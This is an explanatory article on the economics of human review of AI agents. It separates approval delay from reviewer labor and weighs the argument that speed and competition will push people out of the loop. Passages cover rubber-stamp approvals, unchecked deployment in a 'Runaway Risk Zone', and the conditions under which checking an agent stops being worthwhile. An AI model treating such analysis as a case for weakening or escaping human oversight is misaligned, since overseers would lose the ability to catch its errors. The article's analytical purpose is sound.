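# Delay and labor as separate costs of human review of AI agents

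## What a human check costs in waiting time and in working time

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an AI agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other software or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains. It plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its programming interface, so most of what anyone knows about supervising agents comes from software teams.

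In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent transcribes the receipts from a business trip, sorts them into categories and submits them as an expense report. The company's system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap amount, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. The employee needs a few seconds to say yes, but if they are on a plane, the report may be delayed until the evening. The check then takes a few seconds of working time and an afternoon of waiting time, which affect an organization in different ways.

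### The kinds of check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents and found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits and standing instructions in advance, plan with the agent, watch it run, and review its output. Only some of this oversight makes the agent wait. Watching an agent takes up the developer's working time, but the agent keeps going until the developer steps in. Setting limits takes some work at the start, but the limits don't delay the agent afterwards unless it runs into them.

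The permission prompt, which asks a person to approve a single action before it happens, is the check that most visibly stops an agent. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can act freely inside a sandbox, an environment with fixed limits on files and network access, and request approval only when it needs to go beyond those limits. Both companies also offer an automated reviewer, a model or classifier that approves or blocks actions in a person's place (Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*; OpenAI's *Auto-review*).

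Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that users approve individual operations in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. They point out that one instruction to rework a program's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write, command and outside call. Claude Code's Plan Mode is an attempt to replace these many short checks with a single longer one, in which the user reads, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent acts on it.

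In software, a finished change is usually reviewed through a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone submits for review before merging it into the shared code. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, lets project administrators require approvals before a merge. Until the approval arrives, nobody can use the change as part of the shared code, even though it may well be correct.

A person can also inspect an agent's work once it is in use, by reading the logs or reviewing a change that has already gone in. Programmers call the second practice commit-then-review. Respondents to the survey in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) strongly opposed giving up code review but found commit-then-review acceptable under some conditions. Reviewing afterward causes no approval delay, but it takes just as much labor if reviewers read as carefully as they would before approval,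 and any mistake stays live until someone finds it.

Most practitioners seem to mix these methods. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, who could choose several answers. About 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, 52% check the result afterward, and 51% constrain the agent in advance.

### One request, from submission to restart

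When GitHub's background coding agent, Copilot, finishes a code change, it pushes the change to a pull request, adds the person who assigned the work as a reviewer and triggers a notification, according to GitHub's documentation. The reviewer may notice the request at once or after several hours, and may start the review later still. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews*, a guide for the company's engineers, sets one business day as the longest acceptable time to respond. It also tells engineers who are deep in a task to wait for a natural pause before reviewing, such as the end of the task or the return from lunch.

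Then the reviewer picks up the request, reads the change, perhaps runs it, and decides. On GitHub the reviewer can comment, approve or ask for improvements. Approval lets the work move on, though it may still have to wait for someone to merge it or for automatic tests to run again. Asking for improvements sends the agent back to work and leads to a new request, so a change that needs three rounds goes through all the stages three times. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after each fix they felt they had to review the whole code again, since the agent might have changed other places too.

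A permission prompt passes through the same stages on a smaller scale. The request appears on a screen, someone notices it, reads the command and answers, and the agent resumes. For either kind of request, two sums describe what the check took:

Approval delay = queue wait + active review time + restart

Review labor = active review time + switching time

Approval delay is the time from an agent's request until its work can continue or be used. It has three parts: queue wait, before anyone starts to look; active review time, while a person is reading, testing or deciding; and restart, between the decision and the work resuming. Review labor is the human working time that the review takes. It includes active review time and switching time, which the reviewer loses in turning to the request and then returning to the interrupted task.

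Only active review time appears in both sums. Switching adds labor without adding a further term to the delay, because the turn toward the request falls inside the queue wait and the way back comes after the decision. (If a reviewer breaks off halfway and returns the next day, the pause is delay as well, and behaves like a second queue wait.)

Companies that measure code review sometimes divide the time differently. Meta (2022) tracks both waiting time and working time for its own engineers. Its "Time In Review" is the total time a change spends waiting for a reviewer to act, over all rounds, excluding the time the author spends reworking it. Its "Eyeball Time" is the total time reviewers spend looking at the change, which corresponds to active review time without the switching. Meta set out to reduce Time In Review and kept Eyeball Time as a safeguard, since a fall in Eyeball Time could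 mean that reviewers had begun to approve changes without reading them, which would save working time only by skipping the check.

Dashboards for software teams blur the line between waiting and working even more. LinearB's *Pickup Time Metric* runs from the creation of a pull request to the first recorded review activity, such as a comment or an approval. If a reviewer reads for forty minutes before writing the first comment, those minutes count as pickup time even though the reviewer was already working. *PR Cycle Time*, from the open-source tool Apache DevLake, adds coding, pickup, review and deployment time into one total, and a long total could come from any of the four. Both metrics measure elapsed time, so neither measures review labor.

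### Putting a price on both

The two sums are in hours, and an hour of waiting does not cost the same as an hour of work. A price for the whole check is

Cost = wage × review labor + delay cost rate × approval delay

where the wage is what an hour of the reviewer's time costs the employer, and the delay cost rate is what one more hour of approval delay costs, in money, for the task in question.

The second rate, the delay cost rate, is much harder to know. It is based on an idea from Donald Reinertsen, a writer on product development, which O'Reilly's *Cost of Delay* summarizes as the income lost if a project comes a month late. Dividing that loss by the hours in a month gives an hourly rate, so a product that would lose $73,000 in a month loses about $100 an hour, counting nights and weekends. But that figure applies to an approval only if waiting an hour for it delays the whole product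 by an hour. If the change would have had to wait for five other unfinished pieces anyway, the rate may be zero. If a developer has nothing to do until the answer comes, the wages for those idle hours belong in the delay cost rate, not in review labor, because the developer isn't reviewing.

The value lost per hour of delay doesn't have to be constant. If a release goes out at six o'clock, an approval at five may be worth as much as one at two, but an approval at seven misses the release. Multiplying a single rate by the delay is a reasonable simplification for work that loses value steadily, but a poor one for work with a deadline.

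*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) gives some idea of how much delay different tasks tolerate. It asked practitioners how fast their deployed agents had to respond. For 66% of the agents, a response time of minutes or longer was acceptable, and another 17% had no explicit limit. Only 5 of the 20 systems studied through interviews needed to respond in real time, including voice agents that had to keep pace with human conversation. An agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians did not. These answers cover how long users will wait for an agent, not how long an agent can wait for a reviewer, but a task that tolerates a slow agent will often tolerate some delay for review.

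The figures below are invented to show how the formula works. They assume a wage of $90 an hour and a delay cost of $60 an hour.

| Check | Approval delay | Review labor | Cost of labor | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt answered in 10 seconds after an hour's lunch | 60 minutes | 10 seconds | $0.25 | $60 |
| Same prompt answered at once, in the middle of a task that takes 10 minutes to get back into | 10 seconds | 10 minutes | $15 | $0.17 |
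| Code change read for 30 minutes after a four-hour wait | 4.5 hours | 30 minutes | $45 | $270 |
| Same change, with a second reviewer reading at the same time | 4.5 hours | 60 minutes | $90 | $270 |

If the person answers after the lunch break, the delay is 360 times as long as the labor. Answering the same prompt at once removes nearly all of the delay but multiplies the labor by about sixty. The immediate answer saves an hour of delay and takes ten more minutes of work, worth $15, so it is worthwhile only if the delay cost rate for this task is above $15 an hour. Google gives its engineers the general rule that interrupting their coding harms the team more than making a colleague wait a little.

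When several people review a change, their labor adds up, but the delay depends only on who finishes last. The second reviewer in the table therefore doubles the labor and adds no delay. This holds only if the second reviewer finishes no later than the first, as when both start together. If the second reviewer starts only after the first has approved, and the change waits another four hours for that, the delay doubles to nine hours and the labor is still one hour.

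A remedy can also reduce one cost much more than the other. For the change that waits four hours for a half-hour reading, a tool that halves the reading time cuts the labor by 50% but the total delay by less than 6%. A reminder that gets the reviewer to start after one hour cuts the delay by two thirds but saves no labor, and it adds some if it interrupts the reviewer's other work.

### Blocking review and asynchronous work

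When a human check delays one task, the effect on the organization depends on what everyone else is doing in the meantime.

A review is blocking if it stops the task until a person answers. Permission prompts usually block the task, and a required approval on a pull request blocks at least the merge. Work is asynchronous if the person does not wait for the agent, and that agent or others can continue while a review is pending. Asynchronous work can still include blocking reviews. For example, a pull request may be blocked for a day while the agent that wrote it works on the next task and the developer plans a third.

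Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and had them draw their own workflows. The developers treated waiting as a separate stage from monitoring. While waiting, some planned and delegated more tasks or supervised other agents, and one said they might do other work or just watch YouTube. Products now encourage this use of waiting time. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes developers letting agents work in the background and creating a pull request when they are ready.

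When agents work in parallel, throughput and utilization become important. Throughput is the number of tasks finished and accepted per unit of time. A reviewer who has six hours a day for reviews, each taking half an hour of labor, can review twelve changes a day. If every change waits four hours before its review, each is finished four hours later, but the reviewer can still complete twelve a day, so throughput is unchanged. Utilization is the share of the reviewers' available time that reviews take up. With nine changes a day, it would be 75%. Adding agents can increase the number of review requests, but the reviewer's limit remains twelve a day unless each review takes less time.

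These figures suggest that with parallel agents, the delay cost rate of a waiting task would fall toward zero whenever there is other useful work to do, but the wage for reading it would stay the same. An organization that removed its reviewers would then be doing so to save their working time, and answering prompts faster would not change that decision. If a late approval still costs money while other agents are busy, the pressure to remove reviewers could come from delay, and faster answers might be enough to keep them. The open questions are which cost actually creates that pressure and whether parallel work eliminates the cost of delay.

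## The view that delay is what pushes people out of the loop

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer and researcher Gwern Branwen, makes one of the clearest arguments that slowness will drive people out of AI systems. It was first published in 2016, before today's agents, and has been revised since. The essay responds to a proposal to make AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which recommend actions and leave people to carry them out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had offered the example of Google Maps, which ranks possible routes but lets the driver choose. Branwen expects this arrangement to fail, partly because systems that act will also learn better, and partly for an economic reason that applies directly to human review.

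The economic reason applies to processes that have both machine and human steps. The machine steps get faster every year while the human steps change little, so the human steps take up a growing share of the total time. Eventually a better machine hardly speeds up the process, and the only large improvement left is to remove the person. Branwen adds that the gain may by then be big enough to justify a replacement that is worse than the person in many respects, as long as it is faster or cheaper.

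The essay's example is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person overseeing the trading algorithm causes half of the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can't make decisions more than twice as fast. A competitor with no overseer doesn't have that limit. Branwen is therefore not surprised that faulty software lost Knight Capital, a trading firm, more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. No firm in that business could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, so when the software went wrong it was hard for anyone to step in before the losses mounted.

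### Amdahl's law and a one-hour approval

The ceiling in the trading example follows from Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, observed in 1967 that adding processors speeds up a program only as far as the part that must run in sequence allows. The law also covers any process in which one step gets faster and the rest do not:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The speed-up is the old elapsed time divided by the new one. If a step that took a share p of the old time becomes s times faster, it now takes p/s of the old time, and everything else still takes 1 − p. As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). In the trading example p is 0.5, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.

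Suppose an agent works on a task for 600 minutes and then waits 60 minutes for approval. The agent's work takes 600 of the 660 minutes, so p is about 0.91. Better models then cut the work to 60 minutes and later to 6, while the approval still takes 60 minutes.

| Agent's work | Approval delay | Total time | Approval's share | Speed-up so far | Further speed-up from removing the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
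| 600 minutes | 60 minutes | 660 minutes | 9% | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 50% | 5.5 times | 2 times |
| 6 minutes | 60 minutes | 66 minutes | 91% | 10 times | 11 times |

The first tenfold improvement in the agent makes the whole task 5.5 times faster. The second less than doubles that speed, and no later improvement can make the task more than 11 times faster than it was at the start. Removing the approval would have made little difference at the start, but after the first two improvements it would make the task a further 11 times faster.

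Branwen makes a small mistake in explaining the law. According to the essay, eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by no more than 10%. But the other steps take 90% of the original time, so the process runs 1/0.9 times as fast and output rises by 11%. The difference between time saved and output gained grows quickly for longer steps. Removing a step that takes half the time raises output by 100%, and removing the approval in the last row of the table raises it by 1,000%. Branwen's case is therefore somewhat stronger than the essay's arithmetic suggests.

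However, removing the approval saves the same 60 minutes in every row. If an hour of delay costs $60, the approval costs $60 whether the agent worked for ten hours or six minutes. For one isolated task, then, a faster agent does not increase the pressure to remove the person.

The pressure grows if the agent has more tasks lined up and can't start the next until someone approves the last. An hour spent waiting for approval then displaces a tenth of a task when tasks take ten hours, but ten tasks when they take six minutes. With an hour's wait after each task, an agent running day and night would finish about 2.2 ten-hour tasks a day instead of 2.4, or about 22 six-minute tasks instead of 240. The delay cost rate in the cost formula therefore rises as the agent speeds up. This seems to be the best version of the argument, and it depends on having more tasks worth doing.

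Even this version supports shortening the hour, but not necessarily removing the reviewer. If the hour is 58 minutes of waiting in a queue and 2 minutes of reading, a reviewer who starts at once cuts the 66-minute task to 8 minutes, and removing the reviewer saves only 2 more. If the reviewer reads for the whole hour, starting earlier saves nothing, and the delay can be shortened only by reading less or not reviewing. Amdahl's law gives the same limit on speedup in both cases because it includes only elapsed time.

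### When the premises hold

The table describes an agent that does one task at a time and has nothing to do while it waits. If the agent can start another task, it no longer loses ten tasks to an hour's wait, and Gustafson's law, in which the amount of work grows with computing power, describes the situation better than Amdahl's. The first task still arrives an hour late. That may not matter for a routine code change, but in trading even a second's delay would ruin the trade, however many other trades the firm was making.

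People in the industry often cite Amdahl's law for a different problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), review already is the bottleneck, and Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO, also found that the bottleneck had moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it.

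Reviewers who can't keep up are short of working time. Changes will pile up even if the reviewers start on each one as soon as they are free, and the pile shrinks only if the company adds reviewers, shortens the reviews or produces fewer changes. The delay in this case results from too little labor. Branwen uses Amdahl's law to describe how long one job takes from start to finish, which is a separate issue, since a person could hold up every job for an hour and still have most of the day free.

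The argument also depends on the human step staying the same length. In *Amdahl's law for AI agents* (2026), Kyle Mathews, who writes for the database company Electric, describes a person who spends 30 minutes reviewing what an agent took two hours to research. The review is 20% of the total time. If the agent takes only 30 seconds, the same review is 98% of the total. Mathews puts the greatest possible speed-up at 1/H, where H is the fraction of the workflow that requires human judgment.

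Mathews does not think H is fixed, however. When a reviewer catches a bug, the team can write a test for it, and nobody needs to look for that bug again. At Electric, an agent took 20 to 30 minutes to apply a change in a communication protocol across 67 files, including client libraries in 10 programming languages. Automated tests checked the result, and Mathews spent a few minutes reviewing the pull request. Mathews estimates that checking it all by hand would have taken hours. This is one company's account of a task that suited automated testing unusually well, but it describes a team that shortened the human step without removing the reviewer. Mathews expects teams to use the time they gain for harder projects that require new human decisions, so H would fall and then rise again.

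Faster agents can also make human review take longer. Boonstra describes an enormous pull request from days of work on a single feature. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reports the complaint that AI quickly produces large quantities of code, which gives reviewers more to sort through, and that nobody understands the code because nobody wrote it. An agent that cuts writing time tenfold but doubles reading time will reach its ceiling sooner than the table suggests.

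Figures from Anthropic suggest that engineers at the company now spend less time reviewing each line of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Review time per line could have stayed the same only if review took at most an eighth of the day in 2024, since eight times that would fill the whole day. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, has applied a similar bound to the same figures. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck and originally took half of the time, faster coding can at most double the output of code. An eightfold rise is hard to explain if the human step takes a fixed time per line, unless that step took up little of the day to begin with. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, and some of the extra code went into exploratory tools and cleanup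 that no one would otherwise have done.

Finally, for delay to push people out of the loop, somebody has to gain from finishing sooner. In trading, a rival takes the deal while the slower firm is still deciding, and in war the slower side may lose the target. Branwen expects such competition to penalize anyone who keeps a person in the loop. OpenAI has remarked that waiting is expensive, so the concern extends beyond trading and war. But most of the deployed agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* could take minutes to respond, and few of those can be competing over microseconds.

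An organization without an urgent rival can slow down its AI agents and keep human review. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, describes this option in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026). Pi, an open-source project, automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted contributors, which limits changes to a number its maintainers can handle. Pi probably loses some good contributions this way. A company would find the policy much harder to maintain if its competitors were shipping those contributions.

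Branwen concedes that legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but writes that "the pressure will always be there". That seems too strong. If a law requires every firm in a market to have a person approve a certain decision, each firm's rivals have to wait too, and much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting disappears. The disadvantage would remain where the law doesn't bind some of the rivals, such as foreign armed forces.

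### The shortage of drone pilots

The essay's military example is about labor. Branwen writes that the US Air Force came to rely so heavily on drones that it had extreme difficulty hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee them, and that there were signs operational pressures were turning those pilots into rubber stamps. Branwen therefore predicts a slide toward fully autonomous drones.

Even if every pilot could answer every request within a second, the Air Force would still have too few pilots, because each can oversee only so many aircraft. It therefore has a reason to remove people who cause no noticeable delay. Hiring more pilots would solve the Air Force's problem, but hiring more overseers wouldn't help the trading firm, because a second overseer reacts no faster than the first. The firm therefore has a reason to remove people even though it spends almost nothing on their wages.

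Branwen does not separate these cases, writing of replacing a person with an AI that is superior in "some key aspect like cost or speed". (He also argues that overseers may come to cause more errors than they correct, which would be a reason to drop even a free and instant check.) The distinction hardly matters for a general prediction that people will leave the loop, since delay and labor would both push them out, but it matters a great deal for anyone hoping to keep them there, because quicker answers would relieve only the trading firm's problem. The two problems are also easy to confuse from outside, since a shortage of overseers produces queues that look like slow approval.

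### Google DeepMind's figures

In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published figures that look like a real case of Amdahl's law. Its safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although some components of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. AI was by then writing most of the laboratory's production code, as the news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate.

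This is what we would expect if Branwen's argument is right. One step, writing code, became much faster, but people stayed involved in most of the work and the whole process did not speed up noticeably. But the figures don't show that approval delay was the reason.

The 88% figure is a share of changes, whereas Amdahl's law needs a share of time. If people spent one minute on each of those changes, their share of the total time could be tiny. The figure also doesn't count approvals. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the underlying numbers. AI made 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests counted as fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1% took three or more. An engineer might have given three instructions in quick succession, so that the agent never waited long for an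 answer. A change in the autonomous group might still have waited all night for approval, since people at Google review AI-generated code before using it, as The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* (2026) reports.

The human step also may not have been the slowest one left. Huxiu applies Amdahl's law to the same laboratory and finds the bottleneck in training runs that take months and new chips and data centers that take years. One Google employee told 404 Media that with code generation no longer the constraint, "everything else has become the bottleneck", and listed testing and build times, slow infrastructure, and human review delays. If the six-minute task in the table also needed two hours of building and testing, removing the one-hour approval would make it about 1.5 times as fast, instead of 11 times as fast.

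If people were the bottleneck, the reason could have been their limited working time rather than delay. Researchers who must steer nearly nine in ten changes can handle only so many in a day, even if no change ever waits for them. Either delay or labor would have left the laboratory writing code quickly while research progressed at a steady pace. Telling them apart would require a record of how long changes waited for a person, and evidence that research sped up when the waits got shorter.

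Gains can be large even when people are involved. The Decoder reports that agents and developers working together at Google completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. If the human steps took as long as before, they made up at most a sixth of the original time. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement makes the October report weaker evidence of a hard ceiling, although both could be true, since AI can contribute a lot to progress without measurably changing its pace.

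Anthropic's engineers also still direct and review Claude's code, yet the company seems to have sped up considerably. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied the company for 11 weeks and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,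 2026), so outsiders can't check whether that analysis covered the time work spends waiting for a reviewer.

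## The view that parallel agents make delay cheap and leave labor as the limit

Amdahl's law takes a job of fixed size and gives the most it can speed up. John Gustafson, an American computer scientist, noticed at Sandia National Labs that people who get a larger computer seldom use it to finish the same job sooner. They run a larger job. Gustafson's law therefore fixes the time and lets the amount of work grow:

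Scaled speed-up = s + (1 − s) × N

Here N is the number of processors, and s is the share of the running time spent on steps only one processor can do. Suppose a simulation runs for eight hours, one of them serial, so s is 0.125. With 10 processors it does 8.9 times as much work as a single processor could in eight hours, and with 100 processors it does 87.6 times as much. Under Amdahl's law, a fixed job that takes one processor eight hours, with the same serial hour, could never run more than 8 times as fast.

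The software engineer Lorin Hochstein applies Gustafson's observation to coding agents in *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (Surfing Complexity). Hochstein expects programmers to use the time that agents save to do more work, because organizations tend to push systems to full capacity. A programmer starts an agent, does something else while it runs, and comes back when it needs input. They then add a second agent and a third. Each agent needs some coordination, and Hochstein expects people to keep adding agents until the human work of coordinating them becomes the bottleneck.

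The growth has to stop somewhere because the formula gives large gains only if the serial hour stays an hour as the work grows. Loading a program may take about as long for a large simulation as for a small one, but every extra change an agent produces needs its own review. If a review takes half an hour, ten changes need five hours of a person's time and a hundred need fifty. Gustafson's law explains why a company would want to run more agents, but it doesn't imply that accepted work will rise to match.

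### How many tasks must be open at once

For the reviewer who clears 12 changes in a six-hour day, a longer wait doesn't lower the number finished. It raises the number of unfinished tasks, by an amount that follows from Little's law, a result in queueing theory:

Tasks in progress = throughput × elapsed time

Suppose that an agent needs three hours to produce a change, and that the clock runs only during the reviewer's six hours. At 12 changes a day, the numbers come out like this:

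| Approval delay | Tasks an agent is working on | Tasks waiting or in review | Total in progress | Finished per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (no queue) | 6 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 day | 6 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 days | 6 | 24 | 30 | 12 |

If every agent sits idle until someone approves its change, a company with a two-day delay needs 30 agents to keep one reviewer busy. If agents go straight on to the next task, six are enough, and 24 finished changes wait in a queue. Either way, the company gets its first change two days later than it would without the delay, and then gets 12 a day.

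The law also works in the other direction. When each agent waits for approval before starting again, seven agents keep the reviewer fully occupied. Twenty agents still finish only 12 changes a day, but each change now takes 10 hours from start to finish, of which it spends 6.5 in the queue. Every agent after the seventh lengthens the wait and adds nothing to output. (Little's law describes long-run averages, when about as many tasks finish as start. Agents that turn out 15 changes a day without waiting would add three to the pile every day, and the delay would never settle.)

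This ceiling can make an hour of the reviewer's time worth much more than the wage. Suppose the agents could produce 30 good changes a day, each worth $200 to the company. A reviewer who costs $540 a day, at $90 an hour, has time to read only 12 of them, so the company loses $3,600 a day on the other 18. That loss is a far stronger reason to drop the review than the wages are, but it is also a reason to hire. With two and a half reviewers, the company could accept all 30 changes for $1,350 a day in wages, and dropping the review would then save only those wages. Labor therefore gives a company the strongest reason to drop the review when it can't find more qualified reviewers.

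### Programmers who run several agents

Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, doubted at first that a second agent would help someone who could hardly keep up with one. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) calls the speed of review the "natural bottleneck" and reports being able to review and land only one significant change at a time. Willison still began running agents in parallel, mostly on work that needs little reading. The agents build prototypes that nobody will keep, explain how existing code works, or clear up small warnings in the test suite. Willison also hands over larger pieces of work after writing a detailed specification, because checking code against one's own plan takes less effort than working out what an unexpected change is for. All these tasks take little review labor, and Willison does not choose them for how long they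 can wait.

Other reviewers seem to find the same thing when they receive AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who didn't reject AI-written pull requests as a class. Their willingness to review depended on whether the change had a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it. When those are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, which the paper calls reviewability debt. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Careless use of agents can therefore raise the half hour in the table and lower the ceiling.

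In *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026), software engineer and author Addy Osmani argues that the limit is human. Osmani compares a person with several agents to a lock in the programming language Python, which lets a program create many threads but run only one at a time. Any work that needs real understanding of the system has to wait for the person, so the whole arrangement can move only as fast as that person can review. Osmani concludes that developers should run only as many agents as they can properly review, which for most people is a low single-digit number, even though the software can start twenty.

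Osmani's advice on scheduling makes sense only if delay does little harm. A reviewer who returns to an agent after doing something else has to rebuild the context from memory, so Osmani recommends letting finished work pile up and reviewing four agents' output in one sitting. If reading a change takes 30 minutes and switching to it takes another 10, a reviewer who switches for every change gets through nine in six hours, while one who switches once for every four gets through about eleven. Batching saves labor but adds delay, because the first change in each batch waits for the other three.

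Osmani also says that people who ignore the limit read less carefully, and eventually accept the agent's code because they no longer have the attention to form their own opinion. A company could lose most of the value of human review this way without anyone deciding to remove it, and faster notifications would not prevent it.

### Two models of the human share

Two papers from 2026 use theoretical models to try to derive the limit from assumptions about tasks and people. Neither includes measurements showing that a particular company has reached it.

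Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in an economy:

Cost to automate = entropy of the task / (computing power × (public knowledge + proprietary knowledge))

Cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback latency / expert's experience

Entropy here means the number of hard-to-measure things the right answer depends on. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge grow, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and on experience that people build up slowly. A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the human wage, and it can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the most it would pay for safety. Some tasks are worth automating but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone", where a firm has a private incentive to deploy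 agents that nobody checks.

In the model, total human time is fixed, and agents and people are perfect substitutes on any task that can be measured. Agent work adds to useful output only if people can afford to verify it. Experience makes experts faster but also raises their wages, and if wages rise faster than speed, verification by a more experienced expert is more expensive.

The verification cost, however, depends on feedback latency as well as labor. Feedback latency is the time before the truth about a result comes out, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture investment. Catalini and colleagues include it because the person who approved the work is liable for it in the meantime. Doubling the latency doubles the cost even if the expert spends the same time reading. Latency also differs from approval delay, since an investor can approve a deal in an afternoon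 and learn ten years later whether it was a mistake. The equation therefore supports the claim that human checking is expensive, but not the claim that working hours make it expensive. A separate remark in the paper fits the labor view better. A manager who can judge one agent's output well may be unable to judge the output of a hundred agents running at once, because the manager lacks throughput rather than understanding.

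Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, counts human effort directly. A task consists of E small decisions, and the effort it takes from a person is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The term ν (nu) is the share of decisions that are novel, meaning the agent can't guess what the person wants and has to be told. The other three terms are the effort per decision of verifying the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. Better agents make all of these smaller, but as long as any of them is above zero, a task twice as large takes twice the human effort. In Liang's simulations of tasks with 5,000 decisions, 30% of them novel, a much more capable agent cut the effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task.

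That result follows almost entirely from five assumptions:

- The decisions are roughly independent of each other.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, and a constant share are novel.
- Checking means inspecting some constant fraction of the output.
- The person knows from the start what they want.
- The agent learns nothing during the task.

Liang acknowledges this, calling the derivation "essentially bookkeeping" and naming the conditions under which it would fail. An agent that learned the person's preferences as it worked might need far fewer instructions in the second half of a long task.

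Liang's treatment of teams separates delay from labor more clearly than anything else in the paper. If n people with agents share the work, the elapsed time is

T = c × E / n + (β + γ × τ) × n

where c is the human effort per decision, β is the cost of keeping people's intentions consistent, and γ × τ is the cost of integrating their output, which rises with the agents' speed τ. The first term shrinks as people join and the second grows. The best team size is the square root of c × E / (β + γ × τ), and at that size the elapsed time grows with the square root of E. A task four times as large then needs twice as many people for twice as long. The wait doubles and the total effort quadruples. Adding people can win back much of the delay on a large task, but none of the labor.

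The third assumption is the one most open to doubt, because people can stop checking an agent that has earned it. Solomon Shalom Lijo, an independent researcher, works out when they should. In the model of Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a reviewer keeps looking for an error until further looking costs more than it is likely to save. The best checking time is

Checking time = κ × ln(q / q†)

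where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, q is the share of drafts with an error, and q† is the error rate below which checking no longer pays. In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error costs 600, which puts q† at about 0.85%. If 30% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should spend about 18 minutes on each. At 3% it is about 6 minutes, and below 0.85% it is zero.

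So a tenfold improvement in the agent shortens each review by only about 12 minutes, until the agent crosses the threshold and review stops. To be 95% confident that it has crossed, someone must check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors. At half an hour each, that takes 176 hours, or about 29 of the reviewer's six-hour days. This is a lot of labor, but it stays the same however many tasks of the same kind follow. If a missed error did ten times as much harm, the trial would need about ten times as many drafts.

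### What is left after an expert reviews the work

OpenAI's researchers have put actual times into this kind of calculation. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, such as legal, financial and engineering work, and had other experts compare the models' results with those of people. For a subset of 220 tasks, they calculated how much time an expert would save by trying a model first:

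Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

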